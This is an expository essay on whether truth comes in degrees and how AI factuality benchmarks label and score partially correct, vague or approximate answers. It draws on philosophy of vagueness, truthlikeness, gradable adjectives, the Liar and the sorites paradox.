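# Whether Truth Comes in Degrees, and How to Score the Factuality of AI Models' Claims

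## Four things a score between true and false can mean

Factuality evaluation means checking whether the statements in an AI model's answers are true. A person or a second model compares each answer with a reference and records a verdict. Researchers average hundreds or thousands of these verdicts into the score they publish. Many verdicts are yes or no, but others fall in between, such as "partially correct", "mostly true" or a number like 0.7.

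People use a score between true and false to mean at least four things. The grader may be unsure. The claim may contain a word that only partly fits the case. The claim may be false but close to the truth, or it may have several parts, some right and some wrong. Philosophers had names for most of these differences well before anyone graded a language model, so their terms are the place to start.

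A claim here is a statement in a model's answer that someone can check against the world or a source. Philosophers call what a claim expresses a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* (2005) describes propositions as what is true or false, what people believe or doubt, and what sentences mean. Two differently worded sentences can express the same proposition, so a sensible grader accepts "sasha and malia obama" when the reference reads "Malia Obama and Sasha Obama".

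Bivalence is the principle that every proposition is either true or false. One way to picture it is to sort all the ways the world might be into two piles, one where the proposition is true and one where it is false. The proposition is true if the actual world is in the first pile. Credence is a degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that a claim is true. Someone who accepts bivalence can still have a credence of 0.6 in a claim, because they don't know whether it is true or false.

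### How a benchmark item works

A factuality benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, called gold answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) includes a question about how much heat coal coke gives off when it burns, in million Btu (British thermal units) per short ton, to one decimal place. The gold answer is 24.8. A grader, here another language model, compares the tested model's response with the gold answer and gives it one of four labels. "24.8" is correct. "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but less detailed than the question requires. "28.0" is incorrect. A response such as "I'm not certain" is an abstention and gets the label "not attempted".

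The labels then become a score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and ends up with 40 correct, 10 partially correct, 30 incorrect and 20 not attempted. Its accuracy is 40%. Jackson and colleagues also compute an index that subtracts the incorrect answers from the correct ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100:

100 × (40 − 30) / 100 = 10

The ten partially correct answers add nothing to either figure. The answer "25" for coal coke scores the same as "I'm not certain", so the label records an in-between verdict but gives no partial credit.

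People who write benchmark questions work hard to exclude in-between cases. For SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required each question to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. A question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to specify "which city" or "which company", since both Chicago and the name of a law firm would otherwise be correct. A second person answered each question independently, and the team dropped the question if the two answers differed. After this filtering, the team checked 1,000 questions and estimated that about 3% of the set was still faulty, mostly because questions were ambiguous, reputable sources conflicted, or more than one answer was right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) similarly requires questions to concern static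 facts or specify a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" A cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions is still in use, and *Thomson* (2026) describes its questions as having "single indisputable answers".

All of this care goes into the question and the gold answer, but the model's response can still be vague, hedged, nearly right or half right.

### Four quantities

**Probability of truth.** In a lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, a reasonable credence in the claim "ticket 17 will lose" is 0.99 before the draw. That is how confident someone who doesn't know the result should be, and it does not make the claim 99% true. After the draw, the claim turns out wholly true or wholly false. An organiser who had fixed the draw would rightly have a credence of 0 or 1 in the same claim.

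Wei and colleagues gave each answer an ordinary label and recorded the model's confidence separately. They asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence, and checked how often the guesses were right. If a model's stated confidence is accurate, about 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence will be correct. The 2024 models they tested consistently overstated their confidence.

**Degree of truth.** Alan is exactly 179 cm tall, and a model writes "Alan is tall". Nobody is missing a measurement here. "Tall" is vague, which means that it has borderline cases: cases to which the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which anyone can settle by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can stay unclear after the count. (Ambiguity is a different problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*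 (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which has several separate meanings, such as physical or emotional harm, where "tall" has one meaning with a fuzzy edge.)

Some theories of vagueness give a borderline claim a degree of truth between 0 (fully false) and 1 (fully true). Alan's value is far from obvious. The same encyclopedia illustrates "tall" with a smooth curve showing the chance that a person's height exceeds a cut-off that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If that chance is treated as a degree of truth, Alan gets about 0.42, but the philosophers who invented him put him closer to 1.

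**Closeness to the truth.** Now the model writes "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall". This is false by one centimetre. Philosophers use "truthlikeness" or "verisimilitude" to mean how close a claim, true or false, comes to the whole truth about some matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives the example of the number of planets in the solar system, which is eight. "Nine" and "nine billion" are both false, but "nine" is far closer. True claims also differ in closeness, since "between seven and nine" is closer to the whole truth than "zero or more".

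**Share of true parts.** Suppose Alan is 179 cm tall and has three siblings, and the model writes "Alan is 179 cm tall and has 11 siblings". One of the two parts is true, so the share is one half. In ordinary logic, a claim that joins two parts with "and" is false if either part is false, so one half is not the truth value of the whole claim. The share also doesn't measure how close the claim is to the truth, because if Alan had ten siblings, the claim would be closer but the share would still be one half.

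Benchmarks already treat partial answers in incompatible ways. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) instruct the grader to mark "Malia" as incorrect when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children. A response that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other child counts as not attempted. The grading instructions in *Cortex* (2026) also class incomplete answers as "incorrect". The grading form in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) has a "partial" entry for answers that give only some of the items requested, and a separate "coarser" entry. Jackson and colleagues, however, define "partially correct" as "accurate and nearly complete but not at the correct level of detail", and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses the same definition in its grading prompt. The rates of partial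 answers reported by two benchmarks can therefore measure different failings.

### Why they come apart

The example of Alan comes from an argument by Graham Oddie and Gustavo Cevolani in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Why truthlikeness is not probability or vagueness*. They suppose, for the sake of argument, that vague claims have degrees of truth. Alan is 179 cm tall. On any good theory of vagueness, "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" is then clearly false, because it is precise and his height is different. "Alan is tall" is neither clearly true nor clearly false, and has a fairly high degree of truth. But the 178 cm claim is closer to the truth. Ranking the two claims by degree of truth and by closeness to the truth gives opposite orders, so the two quantities can't be the same.

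The vague claim is further from the truth because the question is about Alan's height, and "tall" fits a wide range of heights while "178 cm" is very close to the correct one. If the question had only been whether Alan counts as tall, the comparison would be different. Closeness to the truth always depends on what is being asked, which a benchmark specifies through its question and gold answer.

Their argument about probability starts with a trivial truth. The claim that the number of planets is zero or more has the highest possible probability, but it gives almost no information about how many there are. More generally, if the evidence is everything a person knows for certain about a matter, any truth that goes beyond it is less probable than the evidence itself, because the evidence doesn't guarantee it. That truth may also be closer to the whole truth. Someone who is certain that there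 are seven, eight or nine planets, and 90% confident that there are eight, should give "between seven and nine" a probability of 1 and "exactly eight" a probability of 0.9, even though "exactly eight" is the complete right answer.

A single question can involve both closeness to the truth and probability. Haas and colleagues give the example of a question about how many citations a well-known paper has, where the gold answer is 120,000 and the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. "113k" is graded incorrect. "More than 50k" is graded not attempted, even though it is certainly true if the gold answer is. Under a score that subtracts wrong answers, only "113k" loses a point. Neither answer gets any credit, so the labels here reflect neither closeness nor probability.

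Probability and degree of truth are the easiest pair to confuse, since both run from 0 to 1. One difference is that more evidence can resolve uncertainty about a fact but cannot settle a borderline case. Opening the sealed result of a lottery moves a credence of 0.99 to 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* uses a man 1.8 metres tall as its borderline case and holds that no amount of investigation can settle whether he is tall. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues, 2026) says that probability measures uncertainty about facts and presupposes well-defined propositions, so it cannot express imprecision in the concepts themselves.

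The other difference is in how the values combine. Truth values in fuzzy logics run from 0 (total falsity) to 1 (total truth), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic*, and the value of "A and B" depends only on the values of A and B. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021) observe in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* that probabilities do not combine this way. On a single toss of a coin, "heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5. "Heads and tails" has probability 0, but "heads and heads" has probability 0.5, even though both combine two claims with probability 0.5. Degrees of truth therefore cannot be probabilities, at least on theories that combine them as fuzzy logic does.

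*Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses the philosopher Nicholas J.J. Smith's proposal that a degree of belief is an expected truth value, the average of the possible degrees of truth weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone thinks Alan is equally likely to be 179 cm or 190 cm tall, and "tall" is true to degree 0.6 at the first height and 1 at the second. Their degree of belief that Alan is tall is then 0.8. But someone who knows Alan's exact height would also have a degree of belief of 0.8 if "tall" were true to degree 0.8 at that height. Even if Smith is right, a reader who sees only the 0.8 cannot tell whether it reflects uncertainty about Alan's height or only the vagueness of "tall".

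*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure degree and confidence separately. In the study, 117 people judged items from nine AI benchmarks, using one slider for the judgment and a second for their confidence in it. One item was the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The benchmark labelled it "unsupportive", but the raters gave it an average of 69.4 out of 100. With only the first slider, a 69 could have meant "moderately supportive" or "probably supportive". The second slider helps to tell these apart, but probably not completely, because the first ran from "definitely unsupportive" to "definitely supportive", and "definitely" expresses certainty.

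Oddie and Cevolani suggest that careful people confuse probability with closeness to the truth partly because "seeming" true and "being similar" to the truth sound related. Probability of the relevant kind measures how far a claim seems true, given the evidence. Truthlikeness measures how similar the claim is to the truth, whatever anyone's evidence happens to be. People also confuse being true with being *the* truth. Many claims about Alan's height are true, for example, but only one is the complete answer. A grader who thinks "that's probably right" about one response and "that's roughly right" about the next can easily write 0.8 for both.

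The table below gives the four quantities for each example claim, assuming the grader knows Alan's height and number of siblings but has not seen the lottery draw. It also includes a new example, a trivial truth about Alan's height, to match the one about the planets.

| Claim | Probability of truth | Degree of truth | Closeness to the whole truth | Share of true parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ticket 17 will lose" | 0.99 | 1 or 0, unknown until the draw | Low even if true: it rules out one ticket in 100 | 1 of 1 or 0 of 1, unknown until the draw |
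| "Alan is tall" | Disputed: no measurement is missing | Between 0 and 1, if truth has degrees | Moderate: it fits many heights | No clear count |
| "Alan is exactly 178 cm tall" | 0 | 0 | High: one centimetre off | 0 of 1 |
| "Alan is 179 cm tall and has 11 siblings" | 0 | 0 | Depends on how far off the sibling count is | 1 of 2 |
| "Alan is more than 0 cm tall" | 1 | 1 | Very low | 1 of 1 |

Of the claims in the third and last rows, "more than 0 cm" scores higher than "exactly 178 cm" on probability, degree of truth and share of true parts, but lower on closeness. Any single number, whether it ranks one claim higher or ties them, therefore contradicts at least one column.

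## Does truth itself come in degrees?

Philosophers disagree about whether truth comes in degrees. If it doesn't, a grader who scores the claim "Alan is tall" at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 must be recording something other than a degree of truth, such as doubt or closeness to the truth. One argument for degrees is that people call a remark "very true" or "only half true", much as they call a glass half full. Another is that someone who reasons by sorting every statement into true or false loses track of how vague and approximate most statements are.

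### Where "true" fits among adjectives

An adjective is gradable if things can have the property it names to a greater or lesser extent. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, treat such an adjective as linking each thing to a degree on a scale. "Expensive" links a thing to its cost. To call something simply "expensive" is then to say that its cost exceeds a standard, which the conversation supplies:

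x is expensive if cost(x) > the standard for things of the relevant kind

Their example is NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission, which was cheap for a space mission. "The Mars Pathfinder mission was expensive" is false in a conversation about space missions, but true in a conversation about things named "Pathfinder", which include compasses and mountain bikes.

The basic test of gradability is the comparative, because only gradable words accept "more" or "-er". "Very" also requires a gradable adjective, but it sounds odd with many of them. Kennedy and McNally found 211 uses of "much needed" and none of "very needed" in a collection of about 100 million words of British English. People do say that one thing is "more needed" than another, so a word that sounds odd with "very" may still be gradable.

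You can test whether an adjective's scale has ends by putting "completely" or "half" in front of it. "Completely tall" and "half tall" sound wrong because height has no maximum. A glass can be half full or completely full because fullness runs from empty to as much as the glass can hold. Linguists call "tall" a relative adjective because its standard changes with the comparison, and "full" an absolute adjective because its standard is always the top of its scale. Some absolute adjectives have their standard at the bottom instead. *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives* contrasts "safe" and "clean", which describe the lack of danger or dirt, with "dangerous" and "dirty", which describe the presence of some.

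In 2021 the philosophers Jared Henderson and Paul Égré independently classified "true" as an absolute adjective, Égré in "Half-Truths and the Liar", a chapter of Nicolai and Stern's *Modes of Truth*. English speakers ordinarily say "completely true", "perfectly true", "partly true" and "true to some extent", whereas a number can't be partly prime.

| Adjective | Comparative | With "completely" | With "slightly" or "partly" | Type |
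|---|---|---|---|---|
| tall | taller | no | no | relative |
| full | fuller | completely full | partly full | absolute, top of the scale |
| dangerous | more dangerous | no | slightly dangerous | absolute, bottom of the scale |
| prime | hardly ever | no | no | not gradable |
| true | more true | completely true | partly true | absolute, if Henderson and Égré are right |

Susan Haack concluded in 1980 that "true" was neither relative nor absolute. One of her reasons was that people say "extremely flat" but not "extremely true". Égré answers that "extremely" also goes with relative adjectives, as in "extremely tall", so it is a poor test for absolute ones. Haack also observed that someone who calls a surface "very flat" suggests that it isn't perfectly flat, while "very true" need not suggest any shortfall. Égré thinks both phrases suggest a shortfall and that a speaker can cancel the suggestion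 in either case. This answer is weaker than his first, since people often say "Very true!" to agree without reservation.

Égré also thinks that "true" has two readings. Write v(A) for the value of a sentence A on a scale from 0 to 1. Then:

- on the total reading, A is true if v(A) = 1
- on the partial reading, A is true if v(A) > 0

"Opaque" works similarly. Opaque glass may block all light, or it may just be less than perfectly clear. Égré thinks the total reading of "true" is probably the default, and that the partial reading explains half-truths. In the Bible, for example, Abraham tells King Abimelech that Sarah, Abraham's wife, is his sister. She is his half-sister, so the statement is true in one sense of "sister" and false in another.

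### From the word to the property

Henderson claims that the English word "true" is a gradable adjective and that truth itself is a property with degrees. He argues from the first claim to the second by applying the best semantic analysis of gradable adjectives to "true" and interpreting the result as an account of what truth is like. Because the analysis assigns a scale to every gradable adjective, he concludes that truth has one too.

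Grammar alone doesn't seem enough to show that truth comes in degrees. People say "very pregnant" to mean that the pregnancy is advanced or easy to see, though pregnancy itself has no degrees. "Very true" could mean "obviously true" or "importantly true" in the same way. Égré considers this explanation and points out that nobody is "partly pregnant", while statements are often "partly true". But "partly true" can mean that some of what the person said is true and some is false, which doesn't require degrees of truth. The claim about Alan's height and his 11 siblings is partly true in this sense.

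Abraham's half-truth doesn't require degrees either. His sentence is simply true in one sense and simply false in the other. Égré accepts this, writing that truth "simpliciter", meaning truth without qualification, must be a yes-or-no matter. He counts a vague sentence as true on the partial reading if it expresses a simply true proposition in at least one context.

He explains "more true" along the same lines, adapting the philosopher David Lewis's account of "flatter". One surface is flatter than another if it counts as flat under every standard of precision the other meets, and under some stricter ones. Similarly, one sentence is truer than another if it is true under every way of sharpening its words that makes the other true, and under some additional ones. For example, a Canadian member of parliament said it was "even more true now" that Canadians no longer trusted the Conservatives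 to protect the environment. If more Canadians have lost that trust, the sentence stays true when a listener takes "Canadians" to mean a larger share of the population. Under each sharpening, the sentence is still either true or false.

Lewis's method explains the comparative without any values between true and false, so the comparative can't show that such values exist. The degrees in the semantic theory are also weak evidence for such values, since Kennedy and McNally describe these degrees as abstract representations of measurement, and Égré thinks it more plausible that linguists can construct them from a meaning that has no scale.

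It is also unclear what the scale would measure. The scale for "tall" is height and the scale for "expensive" is cost, but everyday talk about truth seems to use several scales. "Partly true" describes how many parts of a claim are true, "almost true" suggests that a claim is close to the truth, and "true in a sense" means true on one of several readings. The member of parliament's "more true" depends on a count of people. Henderson needs one property that all these phrases grade, and the phrases don't identify one.

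Poppy Mankowitz's *Not Half True* (2023) replies to the case for gradable truth. Her *One "True" Meaning* (2024) examines the related claim that "true" means different things in different contexts, and lists Henderson and Égré among the claim's defenders. She uses standard linguistic tests. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" can make sense, because the first "bank" may be a financial institution and the second a riverbank. But "'Chaplin is funny' is true, but it is also not true" sounds like a contradiction, which suggests that "true" has no second meaning.

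Another test for ambiguity uses a word once where the sentence needs it to have two meanings. "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" sounds odd because "banks" has to mean both financial institutions and riversides. Yu, who also argues that "true" has several meanings, heard the same oddness when a single "is true" covered both "Grass is green" and a paradoxical sentence. Mankowitz instead attributes the oddness to the lack of a common topic between the two sentences. It fades if someone has just asked for two true sentences, whereas the water vole sentence sounds wrong in any conversation.

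Mankowitz also reinterprets a survey by Reuter and Brun (2022). Participants read that Jill told Robert she would go to a party, but changed her plans and isn't there. Robert, going by what she told him, says she is at the party. When asked whether Robert's answer was true or false, 59.6% chose "true". Reuter and Brun suggested that "true" might be ambiguous, with some people using it for what fits the facts and others for what fits the speaker's other beliefs. Mankowitz replies that the result did not differ significantly from an even split, and that a confusing task could produce the same spread of answers.

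These results count against "true" having two meanings, but they don't rule out degrees of truth, because a word can have a single meaning and still apply in degrees, as "full" does. Mankowitz also grants that such tests can miss closely related meanings, and the total and partial readings of "true" would be very closely related. Still, Abraham's case fits her view well, because the word with two senses there is "sister", and "true" can mean the same thing throughout.

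This argument is interesting largely because it would challenge deflationism, a family of views on which there is little to say about the nature of truth. Picollo and Schindler, in another chapter of *Modes of Truth*, describe two core theses. First, calling a sentence true is equivalent to asserting it, so "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Second, the word "true" exists because it lets people endorse things without spelling them out, as in "All theorems of arithmetic are true". If truth had a scale of its own, there would be more to explain. Henderson questions deflationism for this reason, and Égré thinks the ideal of perfect truth may be part of the word's meaning in addition to the equivalence.

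A deflationist can answer that "true" gets its degrees from the sentence it is applied to. If "Alan is tall" holds to degree 0.6, then so does "'Alan is tall' is true", and the 0.6 comes entirely from "tall". Égré says something close to this himself, since he expects truth to reflect the vagueness of the sentence that a speaker calls true. A deflationist might also accept the linguists' scales as tools for describing meaning without concluding anything about the nature of truth. Henderson's *Deflating the Determination Argument* similarly argues that deflationists can accept theories that explain meaning in terms of truth conditions. Extending that defence to degrees would take further argument, but the distinction between the word "true" and the property of truth leaves room for it.

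### Richard Ngo's case against true-or-false propositions

Richard Ngo's online essay "Why I'm not a Bayesian" (2024) argues for degrees without relying on grammar. Bayesians hold that an ideal reasoner gives each proposition a credence and updates it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Ngo objects to an assumption underneath this, that the propositions are either true or false. He has four reasons:

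- Vagueness: a word like "large" fits some things better than others.
- Approximation: "There's a grocery store 500 metres from my house" is probably true loosely speaking and false strictly speaking.
- Context: someone who asks whether there is water in the refrigerator gets the answer yes, and then learns that it is in the cells of the eggplant. (Ngo takes this example from the writer David Chapman.)
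- Nonsense: "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" isn't true, but it isn't false in the ordinary way either. The negation of "There's a tiger in my house" is true if there is no tiger, while the negation of nonsense is more nonsense.

Ngo concedes that a single scale from 0 to 1 may be too simple. The nonsense case supports him, because the false tiger claim and the meaningless sentence would both have to score 0. *Degrees of Truth, Degrees of Falsity* (2006) describes an algebra by the philosopher Toby Ord in which truth and falsity come in degrees and are partly independent. Such a scheme could give the tiger claim 0 for truth and 1 for falsity, and nonsense 0 for both.

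The commenter who replied in most detail agreed that Ngo had found real problems, but denied that values between true and false help with them. Approximation is the clearest case. If someone says a store is 500 metres away and it is actually 520, the claim is off by 20 metres, and a listener can use that distance to decide whether the claim was good enough. Calling the claim "0.96 true" would be useless to the listener without a rule for converting metres into degrees of truth. *Truth and imprecision* (2024) also treats approximation as a problem about meaning and assertion, and rejects the common view that each expression has a single semantic value in a given context.

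The commenter treats context in a similar way. The person who asked about water wanted something to drink, and the answer about the eggplant misread the question. A number for how much the claim depends on context leaves out the useful information, which is what the speaker meant in this particular context. On this view, vague adjectives also have several interpretations, and the listener has to work out which one applies.

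Ngo answered that sometimes there is no fact to work out. Suppose a friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but has never considered whether humanity would count as extinct if people had engineered themselves into a different species or uploaded their minds to computers. Then no fact settles whether the sentence covers those futures. The same difficulty arises with the grocery store. An error of ten kilometres is clearly unacceptable and an error of one metre is clearly fine, but even complete knowledge of the speaker's brain might not reveal an exact cut-off.

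The critic responded by treating the meaning of the friend's sentence as an unknown quantity in the listener's model of the world, one that remains somewhat uncertain even when the listener knows every physical fact. The critic compared this to a simple model of a gas, in which the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who measured every velocity could estimate the temperature very precisely, but never exactly, and the model contains nothing else to measure. Another participant asked what would resolve the remaining uncertainty, and the critic answered that nothing would.

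That answer brings the two sides closer together, because a credence that no possible information could change looks a lot like a degree of truth. The credence in the lottery is different, since the draw settles it. But credences and degrees of truth still combine differently. The probability of "Alan is tall and Alan is not tall" has to be 0, while some fuzzy logics give that sentence a value above 0 when Alan is a borderline case.

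Ngo conceded in return that values between true and false don't help very much for individual propositions, but said his real objection was to reasoning in propositions at all. He would rather people reasoned with models, meaning structures that represent some part of the world, such as a sphere that represents the Earth. He gave an example of how reasoning in propositions can fail. It is mostly true that the Earth is a sphere, and exactly true that a sphere's surface lies at one fixed distance from its centre. Together these two statements imply that mountaintops and valleys are the same distance from the Earth's centre, which is false. Ngo's solution is to treat the statement about distances as exactly true within the model, and then to ask separately how well the model as a whole fits the Earth.

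The critic agreed that large models are a better unit than small propositions, and admitted that Bayesianism by itself gives almost no guidance on how to interpret vague or context-dependent language. But the critic saw no need to give up Bayesianism to work on that problem. Ngo admitted that he couldn't define the degrees of truth he wanted, and noted that Karl Popper's attempt to define them for scientific theories had failed.

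Ngo's best examples are about closeness to the truth. A sphere is closer to the Earth's real shape than a flat disc is, and he similarly ranks Newton's mechanics above Aristotle's and below general relativity. Someone who thinks every statement is either true or false can accept these rankings, just as they can say which of two false counts of the planets is closer to the right number. The argument from models therefore gives a grader a reason to record closeness, but it doesn't establish that a vague claim like "Alan is tall" has a truth value of 0.6.

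### The argument from the Liar

Another commenter defended values between true and false on different grounds, as a step in the right direction if not exactly correct. The defence uses the Liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is false". If the sentence is true, then it is false, but if it is false, then what it says is correct, so it is true. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently rich language can't consistently contain its own truth predicate under the ordinary rules of logic. People can avoid the problem by using one language to discuss truth in another, but a reasoner that thinks in only one language can't do this when it judges whether its own beliefs are true.

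Intermediate values offer a way out. Let v be the value of the Liar sentence, and suppose that calling a sentence false has the value 1 minus the value of that sentence. The Liar calls itself false, so:

v = 1 − v, and therefore v = 0.5

Adding one half as a third truth value isn't enough to give every self-referential sentence a consistent value. An example is "This sentence is either false or half true". If its value is 0 or one half, what it says is right, so its value should be 1. If its value is 1, what it says is wrong, so its value should be 0. The commenter's solution is to allow every value between 0 and 1 and to require that the value of a truth claim change without jumps as the value of the sentence it describes changes. Plotting one value against the other then gives an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the two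 values are equal, and the sentence can consistently have the value at that point.

Another participant suggested a sentence that seems to break this, "This sentence has a truth value below 1." Any value below 1 would make it completely true, and a value of 1 would make it completely false. The defender replied that the rule against jumps excludes the sentence, because its value would have to drop from 1 to 0 at a single point. As a result, speakers of such a language cannot distinguish complete truth from very nearly complete truth. The defender accepted this limitation and regarded the exact numbers as a way of modelling the vagueness of "true". Words like "every" can also reintroduce jumps. The philosopher Hartry Field has a repair for this, but the defender called it rather complex.

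Égré reaches the same value of 0.5 and concludes that the Liar is a half-truth, like Abraham's statement about Sarah. In the logic he uses, an argument is valid if totally true premises guarantee a conclusion that is at least partly true. The Liar is always partly true, so it counts as a logical truth. But adding it to an argument's premises makes the argument valid whatever the conclusion, because the Liar is never totally true, whereas adding an ordinary logical truth doesn't affect validity. Égré takes this difference as a sign that the Liar falls short of perfect truth.

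Other philosophers solve the paradox without degrees. Nicolai and Stern explain that on Saul Kripke's theory, paradoxical sentences have no truth value. Graham Priest holds that the Liar is both completely true and completely false, and doubts that degrees are relevant. Égré and his co-authors had earlier said that assertion comes in degrees but truth does not. Égré also admits that his newer view faces a version of the paradox, because once the language has a word for "partly true" in his sense, it can be used to build a stronger Liar.

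The paradox gives a reason to consider values between true and false, but it doesn't force anyone to adopt them. That reason applies mainly to reasoners who assess their own statements in the language they are using. A grader who marks someone else's answer as false is not in that position, unless the answer is about its own grade.

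## Grading claims that use vague words

Suppose a model writes "The town is large" about a town with 60,000 residents. A grader who knows the exact population may still be unable to mark the claim true or false, because "large" has borderline cases. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, and the score depends on which theory the grader follows. Many philosophers test their theories on an ancient puzzle, the sorites paradox.

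### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox takes its name from *soros*, the Greek word for a heap, and scholars usually credit it to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two grains don't, and if two don't, then three don't. Continuing in this way leads to the false conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap. Yet each step looks undeniable, because a single grain seems too little to make the difference.

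A grader would meet the same problem with a list of towns that starts with a city of a million people and ends with a hamlet of one, where each town has one resident fewer than the last. "Large" is true of the city, so the grader must either give different marks to two towns that differ by one person or count the hamlet as large.

### Degrees of truth

Degree theorists answer that the steps are very nearly true, but not quite. The degree to which "large" is true of a town falls gradually as the towns get smaller. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, and the computer scientist Joseph Goguen developed this approach in the 1960s. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, defends a modern version. Dorr (2005), in *Vagueness and many-valued logic*, lists the best-known rules, which come from the logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

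- "Not A" has the value 1 minus the value of A.
- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" has the larger of the two values.
- "If A then B" has the value 1 if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise it loses the amount by which B falls short.

Suppose a town is large to a degree equal to its population divided by 100,000, up to a maximum of 1. Then "a town of 60,000 is large" has the value 0.6, and the same claim about a town of 59,999 has the value 0.59999. The conditional "if a town of 60,000 is large, so is a town of 59,999" is true to degree 0.99999. People accept it because they mistake near truth for truth, but the small losses add up over thousands of such steps.

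This explanation depends on how the step is worded. In *True, Truer, Truest*, Weatherson (2005) points out that people also accept steps such as "It is not the case that a town of 60,000 is large and a town of 59,999 isn't." Under the rules above, that sentence has a value of only about 0.6. Weatherson finds this wording even more convincing than the "if" version, so near truth can't be the whole reason the paradox is persuasive.

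Degrees of truth appeal to graders because similar cases get similar scores. Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains that Smith builds this into the definition of vagueness. On this definition, "bald" is vague because whenever two people have very similar hair, the claims that each is bald are very similar in respect of truth. A grader can treat similar cases similarly all the way down a list of towns by using scores from 1 to 0, but not by using true-or-false labels.

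The exact numbers are harder to defend. Nothing about the word "large" seems to make 0.6 right and 0.61 wrong. In *Truth from Comparison*, Marrano (2016) responds by taking comparisons as basic and treating the numbers as one possible way to measure them. A grader could then be sure that "large" is truer of a town of 60,000 than of a town of 40,000 without believing that 0.6 is exactly right.

Dorr also asks how a claim's degree of truth should affect the decision to assert it. The degree alone doesn't settle whether the model should have called the town large, or what yes-or-no grade the claim should get. If "true" means "true to degree 1", the claim isn't true, but if "true" is as vague as the claim itself, the grader still has to decide whether the claim counts as true.

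### Many readings or one hidden boundary

Supervaluationism, which the philosopher Kit Fine applied to vagueness in 1975, is an alternative to degrees of truth. Under it, a claim is true if it is true on every admissible way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise.

In a simplified example, "large" has exactly 100 admissible readings, which set the minimum population at 1,000, 2,000, and so on up to 100,000. A town of 150,000 is large on every reading, so "the town is large" is true. A town of 60,000 is large on 60 readings but not the other 40, so the claim is neither true nor false. "The town is either large or not large" is still true, because it holds on every reading.

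This also gives an answer to the sorites. Every reading has a cut-off, so some step is false on every reading. But the cut-off falls in a different place on each reading, so no particular step is false on all of them. We can therefore deny that every step is true without committing to a particular boundary.

A grader who follows Fine needs a third label for claims that are neither true nor false. That label covers a wide range of claims. "The town is large" gets it both for a town of 99,500 people, which is large on 99 readings, and for a town of 1,500, which is large on only one.

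Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that "large" has one correct, sharp cut-off. They think people's use of the word somehow fixes that cut-off, but nobody can find out where it is. On this view, one step in the sorites argument is false, and "the town is large" is either true or false even in a borderline case, though the grader can't know which.

Williamson explains this ignorance with a margin for error. Someone can know that a town is large only if slightly smaller towns are large too. Close to the boundary, a person who calls a town large may be right, but only by luck. A grader who accepts this should use only the verdicts "true" and "false", and abstain near the boundary. Even supporters of the theory admit that it is counterintuitive, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that how a word's use fixes the boundary seems unknowable too.

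### Edgington's verities

Dorothy Edgington keeps degrees but combines them like probabilities. She calls them verities, defines them as "degrees of closeness to clear truth" (quoted in Decock and Douven 2017), and denies that they are new truth values. *Verities and truth-values*, a chapter on her theory, replies that her arguments for this denial assume a particular conception of truth.

Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how Edgington's rules work. "Not A" still has the value 1 minus the value of A. For "A and B", you multiply the verity of A by the conditional verity of B given A, which is the value B would have if you decided to count A as definitely true:

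verity(A and B) = verity(A) × verity(B given A)

If the verity of a claim is the share of the 100 readings of "large" on which it is true, then "the town of 60,000 is large" has a verity of 0.6 and "the town of 40,000 is large" has 0.4. If a model writes "The town of 40,000 is large and the town of 60,000 isn't," each half has a verity of 0.4, so the smaller-value rule gives the whole claim 0.4. But on any reading where the smaller town is large, the bigger one is too. The conditional verity of the second half given the first is therefore 0, and so is the verity of the whole claim. 0 is the better score because the claim isn't true on any reading.

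Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, reach the same kind of degree by extending Fine's approach. A claim's degree of truth is the total weight of the admissible readings on which it is true, and they prove that these degrees obey the laws of probability. They allow some readings to weigh more than others, since one way of making "large" precise may fit its ordinary meaning better than another. They also note that a claim can have degree 1 in different cases. For example, towns of 150,000 and 200,000 people are both large on every reading, so the degree does not measure size.

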